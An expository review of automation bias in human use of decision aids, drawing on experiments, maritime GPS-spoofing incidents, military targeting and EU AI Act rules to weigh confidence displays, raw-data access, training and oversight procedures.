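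The three experiments are therefore compatible. A confidence signal helps most when it sharply separates good advice from bad and the operator can use it to decide where to direct limited attention. It helps less when the operator can already check everything.

None of the three studies included an adversary. In the one on uncrewed vehicles, students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations at the lower confidence level but only 64% at the higher one. This suggests that if an attacker can make the aid wrong while its confidence stays high, operators who react as these students did will find the error harder to catch than they would with no confidence display.

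### Numbers, words, graded alarms and abstention

Whether an aid expresses its uncertainty in numbers or words may make little difference. Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Bisantz and colleagues in which people judged about equally well with either. They also cite two studies in which Bartlett and McCarley tried a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, and a percentage. None of these improved people's use of the aid.

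Words take less effort to read, but people may misunderstand the boundaries between categories. "Highly confident" might mean 90% to a designer and near certainty to an officer. With the costs used earlier for the checking rule, the officer should check any output with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Even an output whose label means 99% confidence would therefore need a check, but a reassuring phrase could easily lead the officer to skip it.

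Graded alarms have done better. A pressure gauge might have the levels "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" instead of a single alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey found that graded alarms improved performance, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had another task at the same time. A ship's officer usually has other tasks too. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, also used two simultaneous tasks and found that people adjusted slightly faster to an aid's actual reliability if they had information about it in advance. They accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats to gain time for the other task, which may have been sensible.

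Information given in advance goes out of date when conditions change, though. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) point out in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that operators have to readjust when an aid's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources. A display that marks problems in the situation may help them do this more than a score for the advice would. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested such a display with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport in an emergency. Even during normal flight, yellow and red highlights marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. Pilots with these hints thought more about factors the system did not cover, and they decided faster when the system also gave recommendations in the emergency. On the patrol ship, a yellow mark beside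 the satellite position could work the same way.

An aid can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is too low. This prevents a commission error because there is no output to follow. But the decision to abstain depends on the same confidence score that an attack can distort. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes this problem in systems where a small model passes difficult cases to a larger one. Damaged input can change which cases the small model passes on, so it may keep some it should have handed over. An aid that hands difficult cases to a person has the same weakness.

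Designers have tried using a second judgement as the threshold for showing an answer. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), language-model agents diagnosed faults in a simulated appliance, and one version held back any diagnosis whose explanation scored too low for soundness. But the soundness scores stayed roughly flat in the turns before an agent found the right fault, so they were of little use for judging whether it was getting closer. The agents also took nearly twice as many turns when the fault was highly uncertain at the start (4.85 against 2.46), and 21% of those attempts ran out of turns, compared with 3% when the initial uncertainty was lower. An operator would therefore wait longest for an answer when the fault was most uncertain.

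Abstentions and warnings also take up the operator's time. Suppose the patrol ship's aid processes 40 contacts an hour and abstains on 5% of them. If the officer needs three minutes to identify a contact by other means, the two abstentions take six minutes. If jamming then makes the aid abstain on half of the contacts, identifying the other 20 takes the officer the whole hour. An adversary could cause this overload deliberately. Lowering the aid's confidence threshold would reduce the load but let more wrong labels through. Keeping it high would leave nobody watching the sea, and the crew might learn to ignore the warnings.

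An abstention takes less time to resolve if it comes with a specific request. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a spacecraft prototype that, when it cannot resolve a diagnosis, asks the crew or a robot for a particular observation, such as an inspection of a connector that no sensor covers. Tests have shown that its parts work together, but have not yet shown that it helps crews diagnose faults better. On the patrol ship, "Position doubtful: take a radar range from the headland" would give the officer a check that takes a minute. If the display said only "Position 70% certain", the officer would have to think of a check.

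## Giving operators the raw sensor data

Raw sensor data are readings that the aid has not yet fused, classified or summarised, such as a radar range from a headland. When the patrol ship's aid reduces a radar echo, a broadcast and a satellite position to the label "unidentified" for the coaster, the officer needs to see the echo and the broadcast themselves to find the two-mile gap between them. Raw data can also help when the aid has raised no alert, because the echo sounder still reads 20 metres.

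Access to the raw data may not help much on its own, though. The students in Skitka's study could see gauges they knew to be accurate, yet those who also had an automated aid still missed many of the events it did not flag.

### Four conditions

Operators can catch an aid's error from raw data only if the data come from a source independent of whatever corrupted the aid, and the operators can read the data, have time to consult them, and do so.

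A second satellite receiver is not an independent check, because spoofing can make it agree with the first. A source that is independent of the attack can still be wrong. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a "ghosting" problem with Patriot, in which false targets appeared on an operator's screen when other Patriot batteries were working nearby. An operator who distrusted the system's label and checked the radar picture could have found a convincing false target there. Even a radar picture has been processed to some degree, so it is not entirely raw data.

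The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows that operators can have many readings and still be unable to use them. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but nothing in the control room showed that the valve was open, and no instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators inferred that level from the level in the pressuriser, another part of the system, and wrongly concluded that all was well, even though each reading may have been accurate.

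Patriot crews in automatic mode had too little time for most checks. Cummings and colleagues say they had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which was too short to identify a false target or ask anyone else whether an aircraft was friendly. (They link the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 to automatic mode, whereas Kahn and colleagues report that some happened in semi-automatic mode.) The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had plenty of time, but for a day and a half they didn't use the Loran-C receiver, which was independent of GPS and easy to read.

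### What agreement is worth

Suppose interference has cut an aid's accuracy to 60% on a task with two possible answers, "hostile" and "harmless". Suppose also that an operator who reads the raw data without seeing the aid's answer is right 75% of the time, and that the two make errors independently. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* similarly describes people and automation as two diagnostic systems working in parallel. Multiplying the probabilities shows that both are right in 45% of cases, only the operator is right in 30%, only the aid is right in 15%, and both are wrong in 10%.

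| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 45% | 30% |
| Operator wrong | 15% | 10% |

The operator and the aid are both right in 45% of cases and both wrong in 10%, so they agree in 55%. When they agree, they are right about 82% of the time (45 cases out of 55). They disagree in the other 45% of cases, and the operator is right in two-thirds of those (30 out of 45).

The pair does no better than the operator alone. When the two disagree, the operator is more likely to be right, so the aid's answer never gives a good enough reason to switch. An operator who follows their own reading throughout is right in 45% + 30% = 75% of cases, as before.

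The gain comes from knowing which cases to re-examine. Suppose a slower check, such as sending a helicopter to look, is right 90% of the time whatever the first two answers were. Using it on every disagreement raises overall accuracy to 85.5%, compared with about 82% if the same number of cases were picked at random. Both approaches require a lot of checking, since they re-examine nearly half of all cases, and checking only the disagreements leaves errors uncorrected in the 10% of cases where both answers are wrong.

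The result depends heavily on the operator's and the aid's errors being independent. Suppose the adversary uses decoys that fool the eye as well as the aid, so that the aid is wrong whenever the operator is. The two now agree in 85% of cases but are right in only 60 of those 85, or 71%, so their agreement is slightly worse evidence than the operator's own reading. In the remaining 15%, the operator is always right and the aid wrong, so re-examining those cases gains nothing.

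Seeing the aid's answer first can also make operators' judgments less independent. The pathology experts in Rosbach's study could see the whole tissue image, yet on average they moved about halfway from their own first estimate towards the AI's. If operators read the raw data with the label already in mind, some of their agreement with the aid will come from the label rather than the data.

### An imperfect aid with the evidence left in view

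St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested an aid that directed users' attention by dimming the symbols of less threatening aircraft. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft. The dimmed aircraft stayed on the screen, so users could still inspect any of them. In a realistic simulation of naval air defence, 27 experienced US Navy users watched a crowded airspace and responded to aircraft that posed a significant threat.

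Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the dimmed display than with an ordinary one. The benefit was especially large for threats in more peripheral locations, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display. Users spot-checked the ratings rather than simply accepting them, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats.

This is probably the most encouraging result for raw data, but it does not support showing more of it. Both displays contained the same aircraft, and users did worse with the one that gave every aircraft equal prominence. The aid also required very little deference, because dimming a symbol only suggested where not to look first and left users who disagreed with no decision to overrule.

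The experienced users knew what a threatening aircraft looks like, but a novice might have treated "dim" as "safe". An adversary could also learn what the algorithm counts as threatening and fly so as to stay dim, which the experiment did not test. A busy user would check a dimmed aircraft at the edge of the screen last.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, studied a task in which looking at imagery took attention away from other work. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot on a simulated reconnaissance mission of about five minutes. When the drone detected a possible target, they had six seconds to zoom in and identify it from the image before it disappeared. Meanwhile, they had to reroute the robot around obstacles, answer radio messages, and report when a unit on the situation map changed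 position.

In the main experiment, participants did the mission by hand, with a system that recognised the drone's targets for them, or with the same system switched on only if they had been missing too many map changes. Both forms of help improved participants' detection of map changes and awareness of the situation, and reduced their workload. Detection improved more when the help depended on the participant's performance.

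So taking away one stream of raw imagery helped people notice what was happening in another, which counts against the idea that an operator should inspect everything. But this kind of system takes over when the operator is struggling, which is also when the operator has least time to check whether it is right. In contested conditions, an adversary could trigger it by keeping the operator busy.

### Status or recommendation

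A designer who can't show operators all the raw data can still choose how much the aid automates. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, distinguish information automation, which gathers and organises evidence, from decision automation, which ranks or recommends actions. They argue that information automation can be set at a very high level without much harm, while decision automation should stay at a moderate level unless it is perfectly reliable.

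In an air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), participants identified and engaged targets with help from an imperfect aid. Some received status information about a target, while others received a recommendation on how to identify it. Wrong output did more harm to those who received recommendations. Sarter and Schroeder found the same pattern in pilots, who did worse with a faulty aid that told them how to handle ice than with one that only told them where it was.

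Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the idea more thoroughly in a simulated command-and-control task. Participants used one of four aids to identify the most dangerous enemy on a battlefield with enemy, friendly and artillery units, and to choose a friendly unit to engage it.

| Aid | What it displayed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them |
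| Low decision | Every possible pairing, in order of priority |
| Medium decision | The three best pairings |
| High decision | The single best pairing |

The decision aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the advice was right, all the aids improved accuracy, and the improvement grew as the aid came closer to naming one answer. Correct decision aids also made people significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. It fell more at 80% reliability than at 60%, presumably because people had more reason to rely on the better aid.

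Even the full ranked list did harm, although it left out no option and participants could have chosen the fifth pairing instead of the top one. Putting the options in order seems to have been enough to stop people from working out the order for themselves. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo similarly explain that users of an information aid still have to judge the value of each option, and that the aid "does not hide the 'raw data'" from them.

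In these results, recommendations helped more than status information when they were right, so the better choice depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose that, compared with status information, a right recommendation raises the user's accuracy by five percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the average gain is 4 points and the average loss is 6, so status information is better. If it is right 95% of the time, the gain is 4.75 and the loss is 1.5, so the recommendation is better. The break-even point is about 86%. An adversary who reduces the aid's accuracy from 95% to 80% would make the recommendation the worse choice, probably without anyone on board knowing.

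Manzey's team found about the same automation bias whether their aid only diagnosed a fault or also repaired it. This seems to contradict the points above, but even their most modest aid gave a diagnosis, which is already a conclusion. Whether the aid draws the conclusion for the operator may matter most, and how many steps it takes afterwards may matter much less.

On the patrol ship, the label "unidentified" is a conclusion, though it looks like status information. "No broadcast within half a mile of this echo; nearest broadcast two miles west" would be closer to status information. The echo's position would still be wrong, because the satellite position is wrong, but the officer would have to decide what the gap between the echo and the nearest broadcast means.

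### Looking at the data and following the aid anyway

The life-support simulation that Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues used provides the best evidence on the last of the four conditions. It recorded which readings people opened, and these records show that most of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly, but some had opened every reading they needed and still followed it.

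Some of these people may have looked at the data without taking it in, which click records cannot show, while others read it and discounted it. Raw data cannot help either group much, because they already have it. The drone dashboard also included raw telemetry, and its users still often abandoned correct answers, although its explanations may have persuaded them to.

Discounting the raw data is sometimes reasonable. If an operator reads the data correctly 75% of the time and the aid is right 99% of the time, the operator is right in only about 3% of the cases where the two disagree. Following the aid is then sensible, even after seeing a contrary reading. If interference cuts the aid's accuracy to 60%, the operator is right in two-thirds of disagreements and should follow their own reading.

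So the correct response to the same reading can reverse when there is interference. An operator who knows about the interference but keeps following the aid makes the same mistake as the loan officer.

The quality of the raw reading matters as much as access to it. If a reading misleads the operator once in 1,000 times and the aid is right 99% of the time, the reading will be right in 91% of their disagreements. An echo sounder that shows 20 metres where the chart shows 60 is evidence of roughly this quality, at least when the sounder works and the chart is good, but a grainy picture of a distant boat is not. Designers with room for only a few raw readings should prefer those that an ordinary officer would find hard to explain away.

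### Overload, bandwidth and lost skill

The operators at Three Mile Island received hundreds of alarms and warnings in a very short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, they coped by concentrating on a few wrong explanations and ignoring information that did not fit. Extra data that overloads operators may therefore make them more attached to their first explanation, when it was meant to help them question it.

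People can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, even without reading raw data. Cummings and Guerlain (2004) had operators oversee 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in a simulation. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether events came slowly or quickly. Cummings and colleagues note that studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The exact number probably matters little, since it would depend on the task. But these operators only gave high-level instructions, and people who also had to study each vehicle's sensor readings would presumably reach their limit sooner.

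People can miss changes that are visible on a screen. Durlach (2004), as described by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, tested how well people noticed changes to icons on a military map. They detected 79% of changes in position under normal conditions but only 37% when another window closed at the same moment. Opening and closing windows of raw data could therefore cause operators to miss movements on the map that the data is supposed to help them check.

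For people ashore, the communications link may be the tighter limit. If a ship's satellite link carries 128 kilobits a second and a useful image takes up one megabyte, one image takes about a minute to send. Images of 40 contacts take 42 minutes, during which the link can carry nothing else. Jamming could cut the capacity further. Some raw data is small, however. The two positions that would have exposed the error about the coaster fit into a line of text. An analyst's report on a ship's cargo could likewise include the relevant line of the manifest.

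An operator's lost skill at reading raw data is harder to restore than bandwidth. Cummings and colleagues list the loss of manual and mental skills among the dangers of automating too much, and operators stop practising reading raw data when the aid does it for them. In the two-answer example, an operator whose accuracy has slipped from 75% to 60% is no more accurate than the impaired aid, so a disagreement between them does not indicate which is right. If accuracy slips to 50%, the operator is guessing, and agreement with the aid adds no information. Giving such an operator raw data may even do harm, because it could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

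Switching an aid on only when the operator needs it, as in the 2009 experiment, keeps the operator in practice the rest of the time. That seems to be an advantage, but a five-minute mission is too short to show whether the practice preserves skill over years.

### Full feeds, views on demand and prompts

Designers can show the raw data all the time, let the operator open it on request, or prompt the operator to check one named source.

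A full sensor feed is appealing because it withholds nothing. Smallman and St. John, in *Naive Realism*, warn against trusting that appeal, because users and designers tend to prefer highly realistic displays even though people perform poorly with them. An operator watching a live camera picture laid over a chart may feel they are seeing the world directly, yet still be slow to notice that the ship is two miles from where it should be.

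Showing raw data only on demand keeps the screen clear, but it helps only if operators have a reason to open it. In the life-support simulation, an extreme case, every reading was one click away, yet many people did not click. Some users also want more detail than a summary but less than the full data. Cummings and Bruni (2005) showed military personnel two displays for matching missiles to missions. The personnel generally thought the detailed display caused too much work and the graphical one gave too little detail to understand the problem. These were preliminary opinions, not measurements of performance.

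A prompt such as "take a radar range from the headland" directs the operator to one reading and gives a reason to take it. The options can be compared roughly using the earlier formula for the average time to notice a sign, which combines the interval between looks with the chance of noticing at each look. The values below are only assumptions, based on an officer who often glances at a full feed but rarely picks out the one reading that matters, and who seldom opens an on-demand view but reads it more carefully.

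| Display | Interval between looks | Chance of noticing at each look | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feed | 2 minutes | 10% | 19 minutes |
| View on demand | 20 minutes | 80% | 15 minutes |
| Scheduled prompt | 10 minutes | 90% | 6 minutes |

The ranking could change with other values. An unsuspecting officer might open the on-demand view only once an hour, which would raise its average delay to 45 minutes. A well-designed feed that showed the measured depth next to the charted depth might give a 50% chance of noticing at each look, which would cut the delay to 3 minutes, shorter than with the prompt. But that would no longer be a full feed in the usual sense, because someone would have chosen which two numbers to show together.

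The prompt in this example takes a minute of the officer's time every ten minutes. It should appear at fixed intervals, not only when the aid detects an anomaly, because a spoofed aid may detect none. Its weakness is its reliance on one source. If the adversary has corrupted that source too, each check will falsely reassure the officer. A crew that always checks the same headland at the same interval also becomes predictable. Alternating between the radar coastline, the depth and a visual bearing would make a thorough deception harder to maintain.

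Prompts work better against a false position than a false label, because a classifier may be wrong about only one boat, and no single reading can test for that. For labels, the dimmed display is a better model. It keeps every contact in view, suggests an order for checking them, and lets the officer open the original image. The officer can then save careful checks for the few contacts the ship is about to act on and any approaching contacts that the aid has dismissed.

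## Training, procedures and rules

A prompt to take a radar range helps only if the officer knows how to take one, has time to do it, and is allowed to act on the result. The shipping company or navy, not the display's designer, has to ensure this through its training, its procedures and the way it treats people who stop to check.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Warnings alone have worked poorly. Skitka's participants followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives, although all of them correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

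Seeing the aid fail may work better than being told that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 23 engineering students in the life-support simulation. On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they practised with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid might fail, and for about half of the students it did, missing two of the ten practice faults. These students also received feedback on their own detection after every 20 minutes of practice, so that none of them overlooked the misses.

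Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and saw misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
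| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last two rows give the average for all the students because the groups hardly differed there. Practice with missed alarms therefore reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The groups were small (the first percentages fit eight of ten people and two of eleven), but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

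By the second unannounced fault, the students who had only received a warning had caught up with those who had been trained. They seem to have learned as much from one failure during the work as the others had from training. Students can learn this way safely in a simulator, but on the *Royal Majesty* the first failure the officers recognised was the one that put the ship aground.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) that produced the opposite pattern. Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the readings more often while the aid was silent. Lectures can also have selective effects. Skitka's crew experiment also varied the instructions, and *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) reports that training about automation bias reduced commission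 errors but not omission errors.

So the 2010 conclusion holds if "prevent" means eliminate, but that does not mean training is useless. People seem to learn about the particular failure they have practised. If this is also true on a ship's bridge, a course that rehearses only jamming, with its alarms and blank displays, will do little to prepare an officer for a position that drifts without an alarm. The patrol ship's crew would then need separate exercises for a drifting position and for a wrong label shown with high confidence.

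Studies disagree somewhat about how selective the learning is. Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a system to others, and some of the Portuguese naval teams came to distrust their radar after false satellite positions. One possible reason for the difference is that the feedback showed Bahner's students exactly what the aid had missed, while the naval teams had to guess. If so, the debriefing after an exercise should cover which equipment worked properly and which failed.

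These results also don't show how long the benefit lasts, since the students took the test on the same day as the training, and a ship's officer may go years between failures. Upgrades can also undo the training. Kahn and colleagues (2024) recommend consistent design, especially for systems likely to change, because operators may otherwise rely on what they learned from the old version.

### A briefing before a simulated attack

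The most direct evidence on preparing seafarers for spoofing comes from *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), an experiment by researchers at the University of Strathclyde and two other universities. Sixty-one certificated seafarers took part in a full bridge simulator that reproduced a passage through the Istanbul Strait. A control group first received a routine briefing, while a test group received one designed to make them aware of cyberattacks. Spoofing began at a set time in the run.

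Eye tracking showed that the test group did more independent cross-checking and relied less on the main electronic display. The group also had a higher proportion of safe passages and scored better on a combined performance index (*p* < 0.001). Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) indicated greater vigilance (*p* = 0.027) and lower stress and workload. Participants in this group reported noticing odd equipment behaviour more often and being more suspicious of it.

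The drop in workload is welcome but surprising, since extra checking takes effort. Perhaps a strange reading is less taxing for people who already have an explanation for it than for those who have to search for one. The self-reports are the weakest evidence, because anyone who hears about cyberattacks just before a simulator run can guess what is coming. The eye-tracking results are harder to attribute to that expectation. A small *p*-value is evidence that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

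This result seems to conflict with Bahner's, in which 80% of students missed the first silent fault despite a warning to cross-check. The seafarers' warning may have been more specific. Bahner's students heard that an aid might fail at some point, whereas the seafarers heard about a kind of attack shortly before a single passage. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the briefing probably raised their starting probability from near 1 in 1,000 to something far higher.

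That is also the reason to doubt that the gain would last. In the experiment, spoofing always followed the briefing. If a company gave the same briefing before every passage and spoofing occurred on only 1% of them, crews would learn to ignore it, as they do any alarm that is usually false. The briefing would keep much more of its value if the company gave it only for waters where spoofing occurs on one passage in five. The US Maritime Administration's advisories, which Arora cites, already name areas of widespread disruption such as the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz.

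A stronger test would leave several weeks between the briefing and the attack, hide the attack in a simulator course on something else, such as ship handling, and measure the detection delay directly. It should also include runs with no attack, because a crew that has become suspicious of everything may abandon a correct satellite position.

### Cross-checks that fit into a watch

Rood Boven Groen's safety sheet on disrupted GPS signals repeats the standard advice that crews should never navigate by satellite alone, and should continuously verify the position by radar, visual bearings, the echo sounder and other methods. One of these is parallel indexing, in which the officer draws a line on the radar screen parallel to the planned track, at the distance at which the ship should pass a headland. If the headland's echo leaves the line, the ship is off its track, whatever the satellite receiver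 displays. The advice also lists cross-checks on the electronic chart, but these are independent of the satellite receiver only if the officer enters a fix from another source.

An officer with other duties will interpret an instruction to check "continuously" as "when possible". A usable procedure specifies the source, the interval, the tolerance and the action. For the patrol ship it might read: "Every ten minutes, compare a radar range from a charted headland with the displayed position. If they differ by more than a quarter of a mile, stop using the satellite position and call the master." An inspector can then check the log and the radar recording to see whether the crew did this.

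Procedures also have to match the attack. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for the Strait of Hormuz, warns that attackers have broadcast false AIS contacts close to a ship's course to make it turn or change speed. The guidance puts visual and radar observation first. If, for example, half of such contacts were false and the radar picked up 95% of real ships at that range, a contact with no echo would have about a 5% chance of being real. The missing echo would be good evidence of deception, but an officer should still slow down or take a closer look before sailing through the contact's reported position.

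All this takes time, which somebody has to set aside in advance. Suppose that each hour the officer spends a minute on each of 40 contacts, a minute on each of six position checks, and ten minutes on the radio and the log, for a total of 56 minutes. If interference means that just two contacts each take three more minutes to identify, the total rises to 62 minutes and the officer will drop something. The position checks are the most likely to be dropped, because skipping one usually has no visible effect. A procedure can prevent this by stating which other task to drop, or when the officer must call a second person to the bridge.

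The officer also needs authority to stop. If intercepting the wrong vessel would do 100 units of harm and pausing to check would do 1 unit, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1%. But officers who expect trouble for every needless delay will count that against pausing too. If the expected trouble adds 30 units, they will not pause until the chance of an error exceeds 31%. A commander who wants early warnings therefore has to accept many pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, without punishing officers for them.

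The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO has proposed adding some of this to the international standards for training seafarers, as a new competency for officers of the watch. Its marine director, Belcher, lists the proposal alongside better receivers and the advice "Trust your eyes and use them!" He also describes a ship that a faked signal placed somewhere it had never called, without anyone on board knowing. In such a case, looking out of the window would not show the crew what others see on their screens, so someone ashore has to tell them.

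### Accountability and feedback

Holding people accountable for their errors can encourage them to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. By contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots checked more if they already felt accountable, but not when the experimenters held them accountable.

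*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which presents parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that feeling accountable was linked to checking in students as well as pilots. If the feeling does make people check, experimenters may not be able to create it in pilots, who already answer for their passengers' lives.

What officers are held accountable for probably also affects how carefully they check an aid's output. If a navy questions officers only after a bad interception, and the aid is wrong once in 100 outputs, 99% of unchecked labels will never lead to a question. Yet the officer's failure to check is the same whether the label was right or wrong. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, including successful ones, would hold officers accountable for checking rather than for whether the aid happened to be right.

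Such reviews can also give feedback to officers who miss it because they rarely check. After a patrol, staff can compare the recorded satellite track and radar picture for every hour, and tell the crew how often and where the position was wrong. The feedback should identify the source of each error, so that crews do not correct the wrong thing, as Parakh and Feigh's players often did.

### Training for decisions on the use of force

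Militaries have begun to teach their staff about AI. The US Department of Defense's 2020 AI education strategy divides learners into six groups, from those who lead AI work to those who only use the products. For political leaders and the analysts who advise them on going to war, proposals include role-playing games, fiction written about AI failures, and a permanent role for someone to challenge the machine's recommendations. The West Point cadets, who receive some AI education, followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but their skill at recognising aircraft may explain much of the difference.

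Bahner's results suggest that players in a war game should experience a real failure of the aid, not just discuss one. The organisers could give the players a wrong recommendation and the intercept that contradicts it, then record who opens the intercept. They should test the duty to challenge in the same way, because a challenger who reads only the AI's summary has no evidence to dispute it with.

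In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose stricter rules for the Pentagon. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, and the systems would keep readable records of their reasoning for later audit. Lawyers would review such systems as a means or method of warfare, and training would cover commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

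Naming a responsible person is easy to verify, but experiments on accountability give only mixed support for the idea that it makes people check more carefully. The review requirement might do more if staff had time for it. Suppose 1,000 targets pass through four stages in a day, with a careful five-minute review at each stage. The reviews would take 333 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each of twenty staff. Unless the command hired more people or approved fewer targets a day, staff told to "carefully review" each target would soon only glance at it.

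In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) accepts that militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and argues that they should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human. British targeting doctrine offers a starting point because it separates the legal adviser's question of whether forces could lawfully strike from the policy adviser's question of whether they should. A lawful strike on a correctly identified commander might still break up a coalition. This division could save reviewers' time for questions that the aid does not cover, but it offers no protection if the identification on which both advisers rely is wrong.

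### What the rules require

Several legal and political texts now name automation bias, the most detailed being the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

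The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, under the new dates given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For equipment under the EU's marine and civil aviation laws, it mostly leaves the requirements to future rules under those laws. Article 14 therefore has little direct effect on decision aids in warships or airliners, though it may influence what their designers regard as good practice.

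| Text | What it covers | What it asks for on automation bias | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, with the exclusions above | Design that lets overseers stay aware of it | Law, with duties from late 2027 |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Military AI | Training for those who use AI or approve its use | Voluntary; nearly 60 states by October 2024 |
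| UN expert group's text of May 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Measures against it | Provisional |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Nothing for decision aids, which it does not cover | Department policy |

The Political Declaration, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, states that personnel should understand the systems well enough to make judgments suited to the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The wording covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, so it would apply to the commander who never saw the chatbot's sources. Under the UN group's text, states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That text concerns weapons, so it may not cover an aid that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify the same gap in the Pentagon's directive,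 which is based on the assumption that a system leaves human judgment intact if a person makes the final decision.

Some of these duties are easy to test. An inspector can check whether a stop control works, whether training took place, and whether the person on watch had authority to override the aid. Testing awareness is less useful. A paragraph in the manual and a signature might satisfy Article 14's wording, but awareness may not prevent errors. Skitka's participants would have passed a quiz on which instruments to believe, yet many still followed the aid when it was wrong.

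Article 14 comes closer to what the experiments suggest in its rule for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The rule generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, caught no more errors than people working alone. An inspector could check whether the second person recorded an answer before seeing the first person's.

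The UN text's "detect" also allows measurement, since an organisation can detect automation bias only by giving people wrong outputs and counting how many they accept. For example, an inspector could insert one wrong label into a simulator session for each of 29 officers. If all 29 reject it and they are a fair sample, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of officers would accept such a label. If the true rate were 10%, all 29 would reject it only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). The sessions must also include correct labels, or a crew that rejected everything would pass.
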